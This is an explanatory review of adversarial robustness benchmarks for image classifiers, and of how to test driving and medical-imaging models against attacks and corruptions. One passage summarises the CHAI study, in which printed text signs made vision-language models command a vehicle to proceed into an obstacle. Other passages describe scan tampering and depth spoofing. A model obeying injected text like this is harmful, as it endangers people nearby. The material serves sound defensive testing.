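Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over an image, and Transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how to relate them. The researchers ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images over a range of budgets.

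Some of the more accurate standard models, including Swin-B (83.4% clean accuracy), again lost accuracy faster as the budget grew. The plain Vision Transformer (ViT) held up best under larger budgets, though its versions trained only on ImageNet have just 74% to 76% clean accuracy. With extra training data, however, higher accuracy did not always come with lower robustness. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, made both designs more accurate, but it made ViT more robust and Swin less robust.

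Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested many more models and found the opposite overall relationship. Across 326 ImageNet models, the more accurate ones tended to be more robust. The researchers attacked each model at 8/255 with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, divided the accuracy under each attack by clean accuracy, and took the geometric mean of the two ratios. A score of 0.5 means the model keeps roughly half of its correct answers under attack.

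Hesse and colleagues compared 19 standard models with versions trained on a long modern schedule called A1. Under the first two attacks, the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.47 with A1 training, close to the 0.52 for a group of adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the A1 models scored only 0.05, so most of their apparent robustness came from the first two attacks missing many errors.

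Hesse and colleagues repeated the whole correlation analysis with AutoAttack and report that every statistically significant conclusion stayed the same, so the positive relationship doesn't depend on the weaker attacks. It is still of little use for a safety decision, because a rank correlation reflects only the order of the models, and AutoAttack reduced nearly all of those without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. A model with 4% accuracy ranks above one with 2%, but both are too inaccurate to use where an attack is possible.

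### Adversarially trained models compared with one another

Adversarial training makes the differences large enough to matter. Liu and colleagues trained several designs against three-step PGD at 4/255. The table below shows each design's clean accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, both after this training and after ordinary training on ImageNet alone. It also shows the adversarially trained models' accuracy under AutoAttack on the sample of 1,000. The gap column is the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy minus the standard model's.

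| Design | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Gap (points) | Robust accuracy at 4/255, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 75.9% | 66.1% | −9.8 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | 77.3% | 70.4% | −6.9 | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 57 | 78.2% | 72.4% | −5.8 | 46.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 66 | 81.5% | 70.1% | −11.4 | 39.3% |
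| ViT-S | 21 | 74.4% | 70.2% | −4.2 | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 83 | 75.8% | 73.4% | −2.4 | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | 83.2% | 76.1% | −7.1 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | 83.8% | 77.1% | −6.7 | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 84.3% | 78.1% | −6.2 | 60.1% |
| Swin-S | 47 | 83.2% | 75.8% | −7.4 | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 84 | 83.4% | 76.8% | −6.6 | 57.3% |
| Swin-L | 187 | none tested | 78.7% | – | 62.3% |

Clean and robust accuracy rise together here. ResNet-50 is last on both measures and Swin-L is first on both. Within the ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin families, each larger adversarially trained model is more accurate on both measures than the smaller ones and has a smaller clean-accuracy gap. This fits Mądry and colleagues' earlier finding that networks need enough capacity to learn from attacked images. Across designs, however, larger models are not always more robust. Wide-ResNet-50 has more parameters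 than ResNet-152 but is 7.4 points less robust, and ViT-B is 7.6 points less robust than Swin-B at almost the same size.

The table's robust accuracies are based on only 1,000 images, so chance can move one near 60% by about 3 points in either direction. The 2.2-point difference between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L is therefore too small to show which is more robust, or whether Transformers have any advantage over modern CNNs.

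The training recipe can matter as much as the design. Without extra techniques, adversarially trained Swin-S had 73.9% clean accuracy on the 1,000 images and 48.7% under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues added RandAugment, which applies random changes such as shearing to the training images, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Clean accuracy rose to 76.4% and robust accuracy to 54.9%. A candidate that trails on both measures may therefore have had a poor training recipe, and retraining it is an option before rejecting its design.

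Among the adversarially trained models in ARES-Bench, those with higher white-box robustness also resisted transfer attacks better. The same designs therefore generally looked strong whatever the attacker's level of access, although their accuracy figures differed.

### What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

The gaps in the table average 6.8 points across the eleven designs that have a standard counterpart. Hesse and colleagues compared eleven adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard models of corresponding designs and found a drop in clean accuracy of about 8 points, from 82% to 74%.

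Both figures depend on the standard model used as the reference. ViT-B appears to lose only 2.4 points, but its standard version performs poorly when trained on ImageNet alone. When pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the standard ViT-B has 84.6% clean accuracy, 11.2 points more than the adversarially trained one. The 11.2-point gap reflects both the loss from adversarial training and the benefit of extra data, but a buyer who could otherwise deploy the pre-trained model would lose all 11.2 points.

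VanillaBench, Bunzel's comparison from July 2026, makes the choice of reference explicit. It takes 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard and subtracts five kinds of reference from each one's clean accuracy:

- the best standard model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results
- the median standard model on the same site
- the median of the ten most accurate standard models there
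- the best standard model published up to the robust model's own year
- a standard model of the same architecture, or of a related one where no figure exists

Bunzel calculated the first three both with and without models trained on extra data. The next table gives the average gaps in percentage points, with those models included among the references. The last column includes only the models for which Bunzel found a standard model of exactly the same architecture.

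| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Best | Median | Top-ten median | Best by year | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.8 | −11.9 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
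| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −27.2 | −29.4 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −16.7 | −17.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Robust models have lower clean accuracy on average in every comparison, but the size of the gap varies widely. On ImageNet, the average robust model is 17.9 points behind the best standard model but only 8.5 behind a standard model of the same design. The difference of more than 9 points reflects the best standard model's better architecture, larger size and additional data rather than adversarial training.

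Matching models by year barely changes the result, because the best standard models appeared early and were not surpassed. The CIFAR records date from 2019 and 2020, and the ImageNet record from 2022. The median is a somewhat unstable reference, because the ImageNet leaderboard runs from 91.0% down to 38.1% and its lowest entries were trained on only one or a few examples per class.

The architecture-matched gaps come closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but about half of them are approximate. Bunzel matched 184 models with standard counterparts, and 94 of those counterparts are proxies with a related architecture. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would have been more accurate than the smaller one after standard training, the true gap is wider than the measured one. The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2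 track has 95.5% clean accuracy and appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.17 points, but that counterpart is a proxy.

The CIFAR-100 proxies seem to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy has 95.34%. VanillaBench lists exactly that figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. On CIFAR-100, it lists WideResNet-28-10 at only 80.75%. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The exact matches average 14.0 points, but they cover only ten models.

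All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but some of the references may be outdated. For architectures in torchvision, a widely used software library, Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe rather than later, improved ones. A robust model that benefited from modern training may therefore be compared with a standard model that did not. One ImageNet model beats its reference by 0.39 points, which contradicts Bunzel's statement that the gap is "universally negative", and an old reference could explain this. More generally, the reference values come from published papers and model collections, and nobody has retrained all the standard models under one protocol.

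Some of VanillaBench's figure captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model on the ℓ∞ track has a clean accuracy of 64% or lower, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. The numbers in this section come from the tables.

The strongest robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ track have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, 5.9 points below the best standard model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust have a mean of 77.9%, 13.1 points below the best standard model. Combining a robust classifier with a standard one is one way to recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS does this and has the smallest gap to the best standard model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, 4.3 points.

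The gap has also narrowed. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, about 25 points below the best standard model of that year. For those published in 2024, the mean was 77.4% and the difference was under 14 points. It is hard to tell from the RobustBench leaderboard how far the gap has narrowed since, because its newest model still dates from 2024, according to Bunzel.

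In three comparisons on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy for a fixed design by an average of 6.8, about 8 and 8.5 points. They aren't independent, since Hesse and colleagues included some of the models that Liu and colleagues had trained, but the comparisons used different sets of model pairs and found similar averages.

### Larger models and visible changes to the image

An attacker can also make visible changes to an image. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models with six groups of such changes: random perturbations, two kinds of coloured geometric mask, pasted objects, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic versions of the objects. They set no limit on the size of a change, assumed a black-box attacker, and averaged the attack success rates over the six groups.

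Larger models did better. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters went with an attack success rate 13.4 points lower on average, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training images. The line for training data is:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives 36.3% for a model trained on 1.2 million images, the smallest training set in the study, and 22.8% for one trained on 22 billion, the largest. Larger models usually had larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59), so neither coefficient alone shows the effect of increasing only the data or only the model size.

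How the training data was selected seems to matter more than the amount. DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, while the line predicts about 30% for a training set of that size. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher rates. Most of the CLIP models, which learn from images and captions collected from the web, did worse than their training-set sizes would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that poor-quality web data is the cause, but the comparison can't confirm this because the models also differ in design and training method.

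As a check that the masks left the objects recognizable, six people sorted masked images into ten classes. They got more than 93% right at every level of opacity. Several models, given the same ten options, did much worse even at the lowest opacity. The human figures are rough, because they come from six people and 25 images per level, but the difference was large.

Hesse and colleagues found that a larger training set helps less against pixel attacks than it does with clean accuracy and common corruptions. They compared models trained on ImageNet with counterparts trained on ImageNet-21K. For 16 pairs of Transformers, clean accuracy rose from 81% to 84%, and the share of correct answers that stayed correct under common corruptions rose from 69% to 75%. But their score under FGSM and PGD fell from 0.21 to 0.17, and under AutoAttack from 0.09 to 0.05. For 14 pairs of CNNs, both adversarial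 scores rose by only 0.01. The falls for Transformers are of borderline statistical significance, but the results give no sign that training on more ordinary images makes a standard model safe from gradient-based attacks.

### What fine-tuning changes

Teams usually start with a pre-trained vision model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own task. The model they deploy may therefore not be as robust as the published one.

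Ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy without giving much protection against attacks. Hesse and colleagues compared 25 standard models with counterparts that were pre-trained without labels and then fine-tuned in full on ImageNet. The fine-tuned models were more accurate (84% against 81%) and scored higher under FGSM and PGD attacks (0.24 against 0.16), but both groups scored 0.07 under AutoAttack. In a separate set of 13 pairs, the pre-trained models kept their parameters and learned only a new final layer. They were less accurate than the standard models (75% against 81%) and scored half as high under FGSM and PGD (0.10 against 0.20).

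Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training on attacked images, produces robust models, but the result depends on the starting parameters. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Swin-B from scratch and from two sets of pre-trained parameters, and ViT-B from scratch and from the image part of CLIP. They tested the trained models against attacks of size 4/255 on 1,000 images.

| Design | Starting point | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
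|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | from scratch | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | from scratch | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0% | 42.8% |

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K made the model learn faster, but its final results were about the same as those from scratch. During adversarial fine-tuning, its clean accuracy fell and then only partly recovered, so it lost some of what it had learned before. Starting from CLIP was worse by 5.7 points of clean accuracy and 6.9 points of robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues think this is because CLIP's image encoder was trained together with a text encoder, and training had to rebuild it once the two were separated. They tested CLIP with only one model design, so the result may not hold for CLIP in general.

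Robustness gained in fine-tuning may cover only changes like those in the training images. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 models for three epochs, with coloured masks on half of the training images. The models got better at handling masks with new shapes, but not masks with new colours. An attacker who knows which masks the training used could pick another colour.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

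Su and colleagues found that accurate models are easier to attack, Hesse and colleagues found that accurate models are harder to attack, and Bunzel found that robust models are less accurate. These results can all be true because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Models compared | Attack and limit | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 18 standard | iterated FGSM and others, smallest change that works | size of the change, on correctly classified images |
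| Liu and colleagues | 55 standard and adversarially trained | mainly AutoAttack, many budgets | robust accuracy |
| Hesse and colleagues | 326, mostly standard | FGSM and PGD at 8/255, with AutoAttack as a check | accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy |
| Bunzel | 186 robust, against standard references | AutoAttack at one budget per track | clean-accuracy gap |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | 36 with varied training | visible changes, no limit | attack success rate |

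A model's measured robustness depends on the attack. The DINOv2 family had the lowest attack success rate in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, which used coloured masks. But a smaller DINOv2 model scored 0.12 for robustness in Hesse and colleagues' tests, where the average was about 0.2. Those tests used FGSM and PGD, which make small changes to an image using the model's own gradients. Resisting one kind of attack evidently does not imply resisting the other. In a transfer attack, which uses images made with a substitute model, the result also depends on the substitute. Su and colleagues tried 306 pairings of models and found that most adversarial images fooled only models from the same family, although those made with VGG networks fooled many others.

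Two studies from 2021 disagreed about whether Transformers are more robust than CNNs, and Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies' different perturbation budgets. In their own benchmark, a ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 was less robust than another ResNet-152 against attacks at 4/255, but more robust against attacks at 8/255.

Budgets can also differ within one study. The adversarially trained models in Hesse and colleagues' comparison scored 0.52 under FGSM and PGD but 0.68 under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The AutoAttack scores probably use a smaller budget. Two of the models came from Liu and colleagues, whose results at a budget of 4/255, divided by clean accuracy, are 0.75 and 0.74. Hesse and colleagues' AutoAttack scores for these two models are nearly the same, at 0.74 and 0.73.

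Liu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training usually makes models worse at handling natural changes in images, while Hesse and colleagues concluded that it makes them better at handling images from other domains. The results differ partly because the studies used different images. All five of Hesse and colleagues' datasets contain pictures in altered styles, such as sketches or silhouettes. Liu and colleagues also found gains on such images. Adversarial training raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on sketches from 38.2% to 43.6%, but lowered it from 26.3% to 16.5% on ObjectNet, which contains photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

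Hesse and colleagues' score for other domains divides a model's accuracy on those domains by its clean accuracy, so lower clean accuracy raises the score. Adversarial training raised the average score from 0.60 to 0.63, a change that was not statistically significant. Average clean accuracy was 82% without adversarial training and 74% with it, so the scores correspond to roughly 49% and 47% of images classified correctly. The adversarially trained models kept a larger share of their correct answers but probably had fewer overall.

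Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and corruption robustness across their 326 models. When they kept only models similar to those in ARES-Bench, the correlation was 0.65. It was negative among CNNs alone and positive among Transformers alone. Such a correlation depends on which models are included as much as on any general relationship between the two properties.

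Whether accuracy and robustness appear to conflict or rise together also depends on which models are compared. Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L beats adversarially trained ResNet-50 by 12.0 points of clean accuracy and 26.0 points of robust accuracy. But standard ConvNeXt-L is 6.2 points more accurate on clean images than its adversarially trained version, and the standard models in Hesse and colleagues' eleven pairs kept, on average, only about 4% of their correct answers under AutoAttack. A buyer who has already decided on adversarial training can therefore look for a model that is better on both measures, but choosing between the two versions of ConvNeXt-L means giving up some clean accuracy or robustness.

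## Deciding which attacks and disturbances to test

A model can resist one kind of attack and fail under another, so an evaluator has to decide which attacks matter before comparing candidates. The evaluator starts with an error that could hurt someone, such as a missed pedestrian, a misread stop sign or an overlooked lesion, then asks who or what could cause it and whether they can reach the scene, the camera or the image file. The answers determine which kinds of change to test and how large to make them.

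### From a hazard to a kind of change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attackers by which inputs they can give the model. The most restricted attacker receives an image and can make only changes that no person could detect. A less restricted attacker can change the image visibly as long as its content is preserved. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to evade automatic detection because the viewers don't mind. Other attackers create their own input. Some need it to look ordinary to a guard or carry a particular message, as spam does, while others, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone, can use any input. A perturbation budget describes only the first kind of attacker, and only roughly.

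| Kind of change | Who or what could cause it | How to state its size |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to all pixels | someone who can alter the image file or camera feed | ε in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm |
| Large changes to a few pixels | the same person, or a faulty sensor | number of values changed (ℓ0) |
| Printed patch or sticker | someone who can reach the object | share of the object covered, viewing distance and angle |
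| Altered scene | someone who can move, cover or project onto objects | physical dimensions and duration |
| Misleading text | someone who can put a sign in view | wording, size and position |
| Sensor-level effect | someone who can reach the lens, or ordinary wear | position and extent on the lens, lighting |
| Weather, blur and noise | normal operation | severity, such as visibility in metres |

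### A driving camera

Suppose the hazard is that a car drives through a stop sign. Someone at the roadside can put stickers on the sign or cover it, but cannot set individual pixels in the camera's image. Limiting changes to 4/255 per colour value is therefore a poor model of this attacker, who cannot make most of the changes within that limit but can make much larger ones. The relevant tests use printed patches and altered signs, seen from many distances and angles and in different light. If the car relies on a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, the tests should also include misleading signs.

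A vision model cannot recognize a sign that someone has removed. Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even when nobody is attacking it. To do so, it needs a safeguard outside the classifier, such as a map of where the signs should be.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes that an attacker who has broken into the car's network knows the perception model's parameters and can intercept and alter data passing between components. Such an attacker can change every pixel, so white-box pixel attacks are directly relevant. The changes don't necessarily have to be small, because there may be nobody watching the camera feed. In that threat model, though, the attacker has to avoid obvious failures and large deviations in driving, which could make an operator step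 in.

Driving tests should also combine attacks with poor visibility. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports tests of an altered stop sign alone, with sun glare, and with severe fog and low light. The altered sign alone led to unsafe driving conditions. In the glare test, small changes in the sun's height strongly affected perception. An attacker can wait for low sun or fog, so testing each disturbance separately may understate the danger.

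### A medical image archive

An attacker may not need to go near the patient or the scanner to attack a model that looks for lesions in scans. Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), and devices exchange them using a standard called DICOM. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains that DICOM dates from a time when hospital networks were isolated from the internet and assumes a trusted network. According to HIPAA Journal, the company's researchers found 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries directly accessible from the internet. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) report that many such systems lack basic security controls, but warn that exposure is difficult to measure accurately.

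An attacker with access to a scan archive can make large changes as well as small ones. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a generative network to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it, then asked three radiologists to diagnose 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. The radiologists found cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had added tumours, and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. After they learned of the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours. An automated screening model misdiagnosed every altered case. In a covert test at a working hospital, the researchers also connected a device to a CT scanner and altered scans on the network. They list insurance fraud, ransom and forcing a political candidate to withdraw among the possible motives.

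A more robust classifier would not help against an attack that adds a convincing tumour to a scan. The altered scan does show a tumour, so a model that reports one has classified the image correctly. Protection requires checking that the file has not changed since the scanner produced it. The same applies to the attack in *Jekyll* (2021), which adds visible signs of disease to images such as X-rays and retinal photographs.

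Small pixel changes matter more when the attacker wants a person to see nothing unusual. For instance, a clinic trying to cheat an insurer's automatic check might want an image that misleads the model but looks normal to an auditor. The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* describes an experiment on this kind of attack, in which a single perturbation used on many images succeeded more than 80% of the time. Retraining on attacked images largely failed to prevent it. An archive therefore needs a file-integrity check, and also a pixel-attack test if such an attacker is plausible.

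### What physical tests have found

Physical attacks that work on research models often fail on real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. They designed stickers to fool publicly available sign-recognition models, then tested whether the stickers also fooled the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But some attacks worked every time against a particular car's sign recognition, so one product can be seriously vulnerable even when the average success rate is low.

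Misleading text can cause a model to make the wrong decision even when it reads the text correctly. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put a second robot in the path of a robotic vehicle, so the correct command from the vehicle's vision-language model was to stop. They printed signs with wording such as "PROCEED ONWARD", placed them on or beside the obstacle, and photographed the scene with the vehicle's camera in varied positions and light. They had no access to the models' parameters. The table shows how often each model wrongly output a command to proceed.

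| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one example, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision in its explanation but still treated the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. InternVL made many errors even without a sign, and a test that reported only the attack result would not show this. In a separate simulation, a drone always landed on the safer of two roofs until a sign on the other roof read "Safe to land". It then chose the dangerous roof in 92% of flights.

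The robot results are counts of commands given in response to photographs, not of collisions, and both models are now old, so a current candidate needs its own test. Burbano and colleagues also found that some signs had no effect and that wording mattered more than appearance, so a test with one arbitrary sign could easily miss the weakness. Making the model ignore all text would be a poor remedy, because vehicles must obey the signs that road workers hold up.

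Repeating patterns can cause errors in stereo depth estimation. A stereo system finds the same point in images from two side-by-side cameras and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them. In a repeating pattern, each stripe looks like its neighbours, so the system can match the wrong ones. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) tested such patterns on two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo cameras with laser ranging, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, an obstacle could appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

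University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle appear too close. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving system. In simulations, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. The braking result is evidence that the attack can cause a sudden stop in front of other traffic, but it does not show how often a car would hit an obstacle that appeared too far away. Striped fences can cause similar depth errors by accident, so the test is worth running even if an attack is unlikely.

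Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that simply repeating a texture works poorly as an attack when the pattern is a physical patch. Other patterns may still do harm, so one harmless pattern is weak evidence that a stereo system is safe.

Damage to the camera can also produce false depth. For *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one half of a commercial stereo camera and left the other half clean. With the cover on, an area that the camera had previously measured at close to its true distance appeared as a false surface much nearer the camera. A second camera does not necessarily correct the first one's error. More views may not help with a misleading scene either, since *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that visual illusions caused depth errors in single-camera, stereo and multi-view methods.

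### Accidental disturbances and ImageNet-C

Most poor images that a deployed system receives will come from weather, motion or a dirty lens, not an attacker. Corruption robustness is how accurate a model remains under such conditions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and each is applied at five levels of severity.

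For each corruption type c, they add up a model's error rates at the five levels and divide by the sum for AlexNet:

corruption error for c = (sum of the model's five error rates) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

If a model's error rates in fog add up to 2.0 and AlexNet's add up to 3.2, the model's corruption error for fog is 62.5%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average corruption error over all 15 corruption types, and lower is better. ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but had an mCE of 76.7%, so its advantage over AlexNet was much smaller on corrupted images.

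The average also hides differences between corruptions that matter for a particular hazard. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for changes in brightness, 66% for fog and 89% for frosted-glass blur. Someone choosing a model for a foggy port should look at the fog result and the actual error rates, since a ratio to AlexNet's error doesn't show how many objects a system would miss. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles unfamiliar ones.

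ImageNet-C can be too pessimistic for some uses because it treats every corruption as new to the model, even one the model has processed many times. A paper quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that this understates robustness in many applications. For example, a model that has processed an hour of foggy footage could have adapted to the fog.

A good ImageNet-C result doesn't show that a model can resist attacks. ImageNet-C tests every model on the same kinds of image changes and averages the results, while an attacker searches for a change that makes one particular model fail. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attacks. This fits the lack of correlation in Hesse and colleagues' comparison. Hendrycks and Dietterich also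 found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, made a model considerably more stable under ordinary perturbations. A safety case that includes both weather and attackers needs separate results for each.

### What counts as a failure

A classifier fails when it gives the whole image the wrong label. A detector draws a box around each object and labels it, so an attack can make it miss an object, invent one, mislabel one or put a box in the wrong place. Evaluators usually count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The most useful measure of missed pedestrians is the share of real pedestrians without a matching box, reported separately for near and distant ones. Invented pedestrians need their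 own count because they can cause sudden braking.

An error in a single frame may not cause the vehicle to make an error. Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments and each result is independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while a false-sign attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 88% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but Wang and colleagues found similar drops for published attacks. Some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% under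 the old measures had rates of 6.6% or less when the researchers accounted for memory.

Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, for instance to separate road from pavement or a tumour from healthy tissue. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, can stay high even when the model makes a dangerous error. In an image of one million pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 1,000. If an attack makes the model mislabel all 1,000, pixel accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, while IoU for the pedestrian class falls to zero in that image. For lesions, an evaluator should also count how many the model missed entirely, because a high average overlap on large tumours can hide missed small ones.

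Errors in depth estimation can make a car brake for no reason if an obstacle seems too close, or brake too late if it seems too far away. The same matching error in pixels also produces a larger distance error at longer range. In a stereo system where distance in metres is 84 divided by the shift in pixels between the two images, an object 10 metres away has a shift of 8.4 pixels, and reading it as 7.4 gives a distance of 11.4 metres. At 40 metres the shift is only 2.1 pixels, and an error of the same size gives 76 metres. A test should therefore report errors by true distance and count how many would change the braking decision.

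*AD²* (2026) argues that testing one component in isolation misses how its errors spread through the control system and affect driving. A closed-loop test captures these effects because the model's outputs steer the vehicle, which changes what the camera sees next. The test can then measure hazards directly, such as collisions or missed stops.

### The dispute over small-norm attacks

Most published robustness figures come from attacks that make small, norm-bounded changes to every pixel. Gilmer and colleagues argue that these attacks have little to do with security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes and found no compelling example. In most cases stealth helps an attacker but isn't essential. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method works on any model and requires no knowledge of machine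 learning.

Gilmer and colleagues also argue that norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change under any of the norms evaluators use. Two images the same distance from an original under one of these norms can look very different from each other. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should choose a stop-sign classifier that is worse on unaltered signs but better at resisting imperceptible changes.

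Carlini and colleagues defend tests that use small changes as a minimum, arguing that a model that fails these tests will almost certainly fail under realistic changes. The tests can also help diagnose a model, for example by showing whether it relies on the faint patterns that Tsipras and colleagues described. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons other than security to study small changes, so they object mainly to presenting the results as evidence that a system is secure.

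The results on commercial cars weaken the argument for a minimum but don't refute it. Attackers who lacked access to the cars' models usually failed, so a model's failure in a white-box test doesn't predict how often a sticker attack will succeed. An attacker with better access might do much better. A good small-norm result also doesn't show that a model can resist other attacks, such as a sign that a vision-language model reads and obeys, or a pattern that confuses stereo matching. For a roadside attacker, small-norm tests are useful for diagnosis and for comparing models, but physical tests should carry more weight. Small-norm tests come close to the real threat when an attacker can edit the image file and must avoid a human reviewer's notice.

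### Choosing the perturbation budget

The usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 make results comparable with published ones, but they aren't based on any particular hazard. In a safety test, the budget must be too small to change the correct answer. Suppose the faintest lesion that a model must find is 6/255 brighter than the tissue around it. An attacker with a budget of 3/255 can make the lesion disappear by darkening it by 3/255 and brightening its surroundings by the same amount. A model that then reports no lesion has read the altered image correctly. The budget for this lesion must therefore stay below 3/255, and larger changes must be left to the file-integrity check.

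The same ε can also represent different physical changes. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, and software converts a chosen range of them into pixel values. An ε of 4/255 is about 24 units if the range spans 1,500 units, which is common for viewing lungs, but about 6 if it spans 400, which is common for soft tissue. Evaluators should therefore work out the budget in Hounsfield units and then convert it to ε.

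If human review is the attacker's main constraint, the evaluator can show radiologists or other reviewers altered and unaltered images in normal working conditions and measure how large a change must be before they start to notice it. Gilmer and colleagues note that this depends on how much time people have and whether they are looking for differences, so a result from a careful laboratory comparison may not apply to a busy clinic. The upper limit for the test is the smaller of the change that reviewers would notice and the change that could alter the correct answer.

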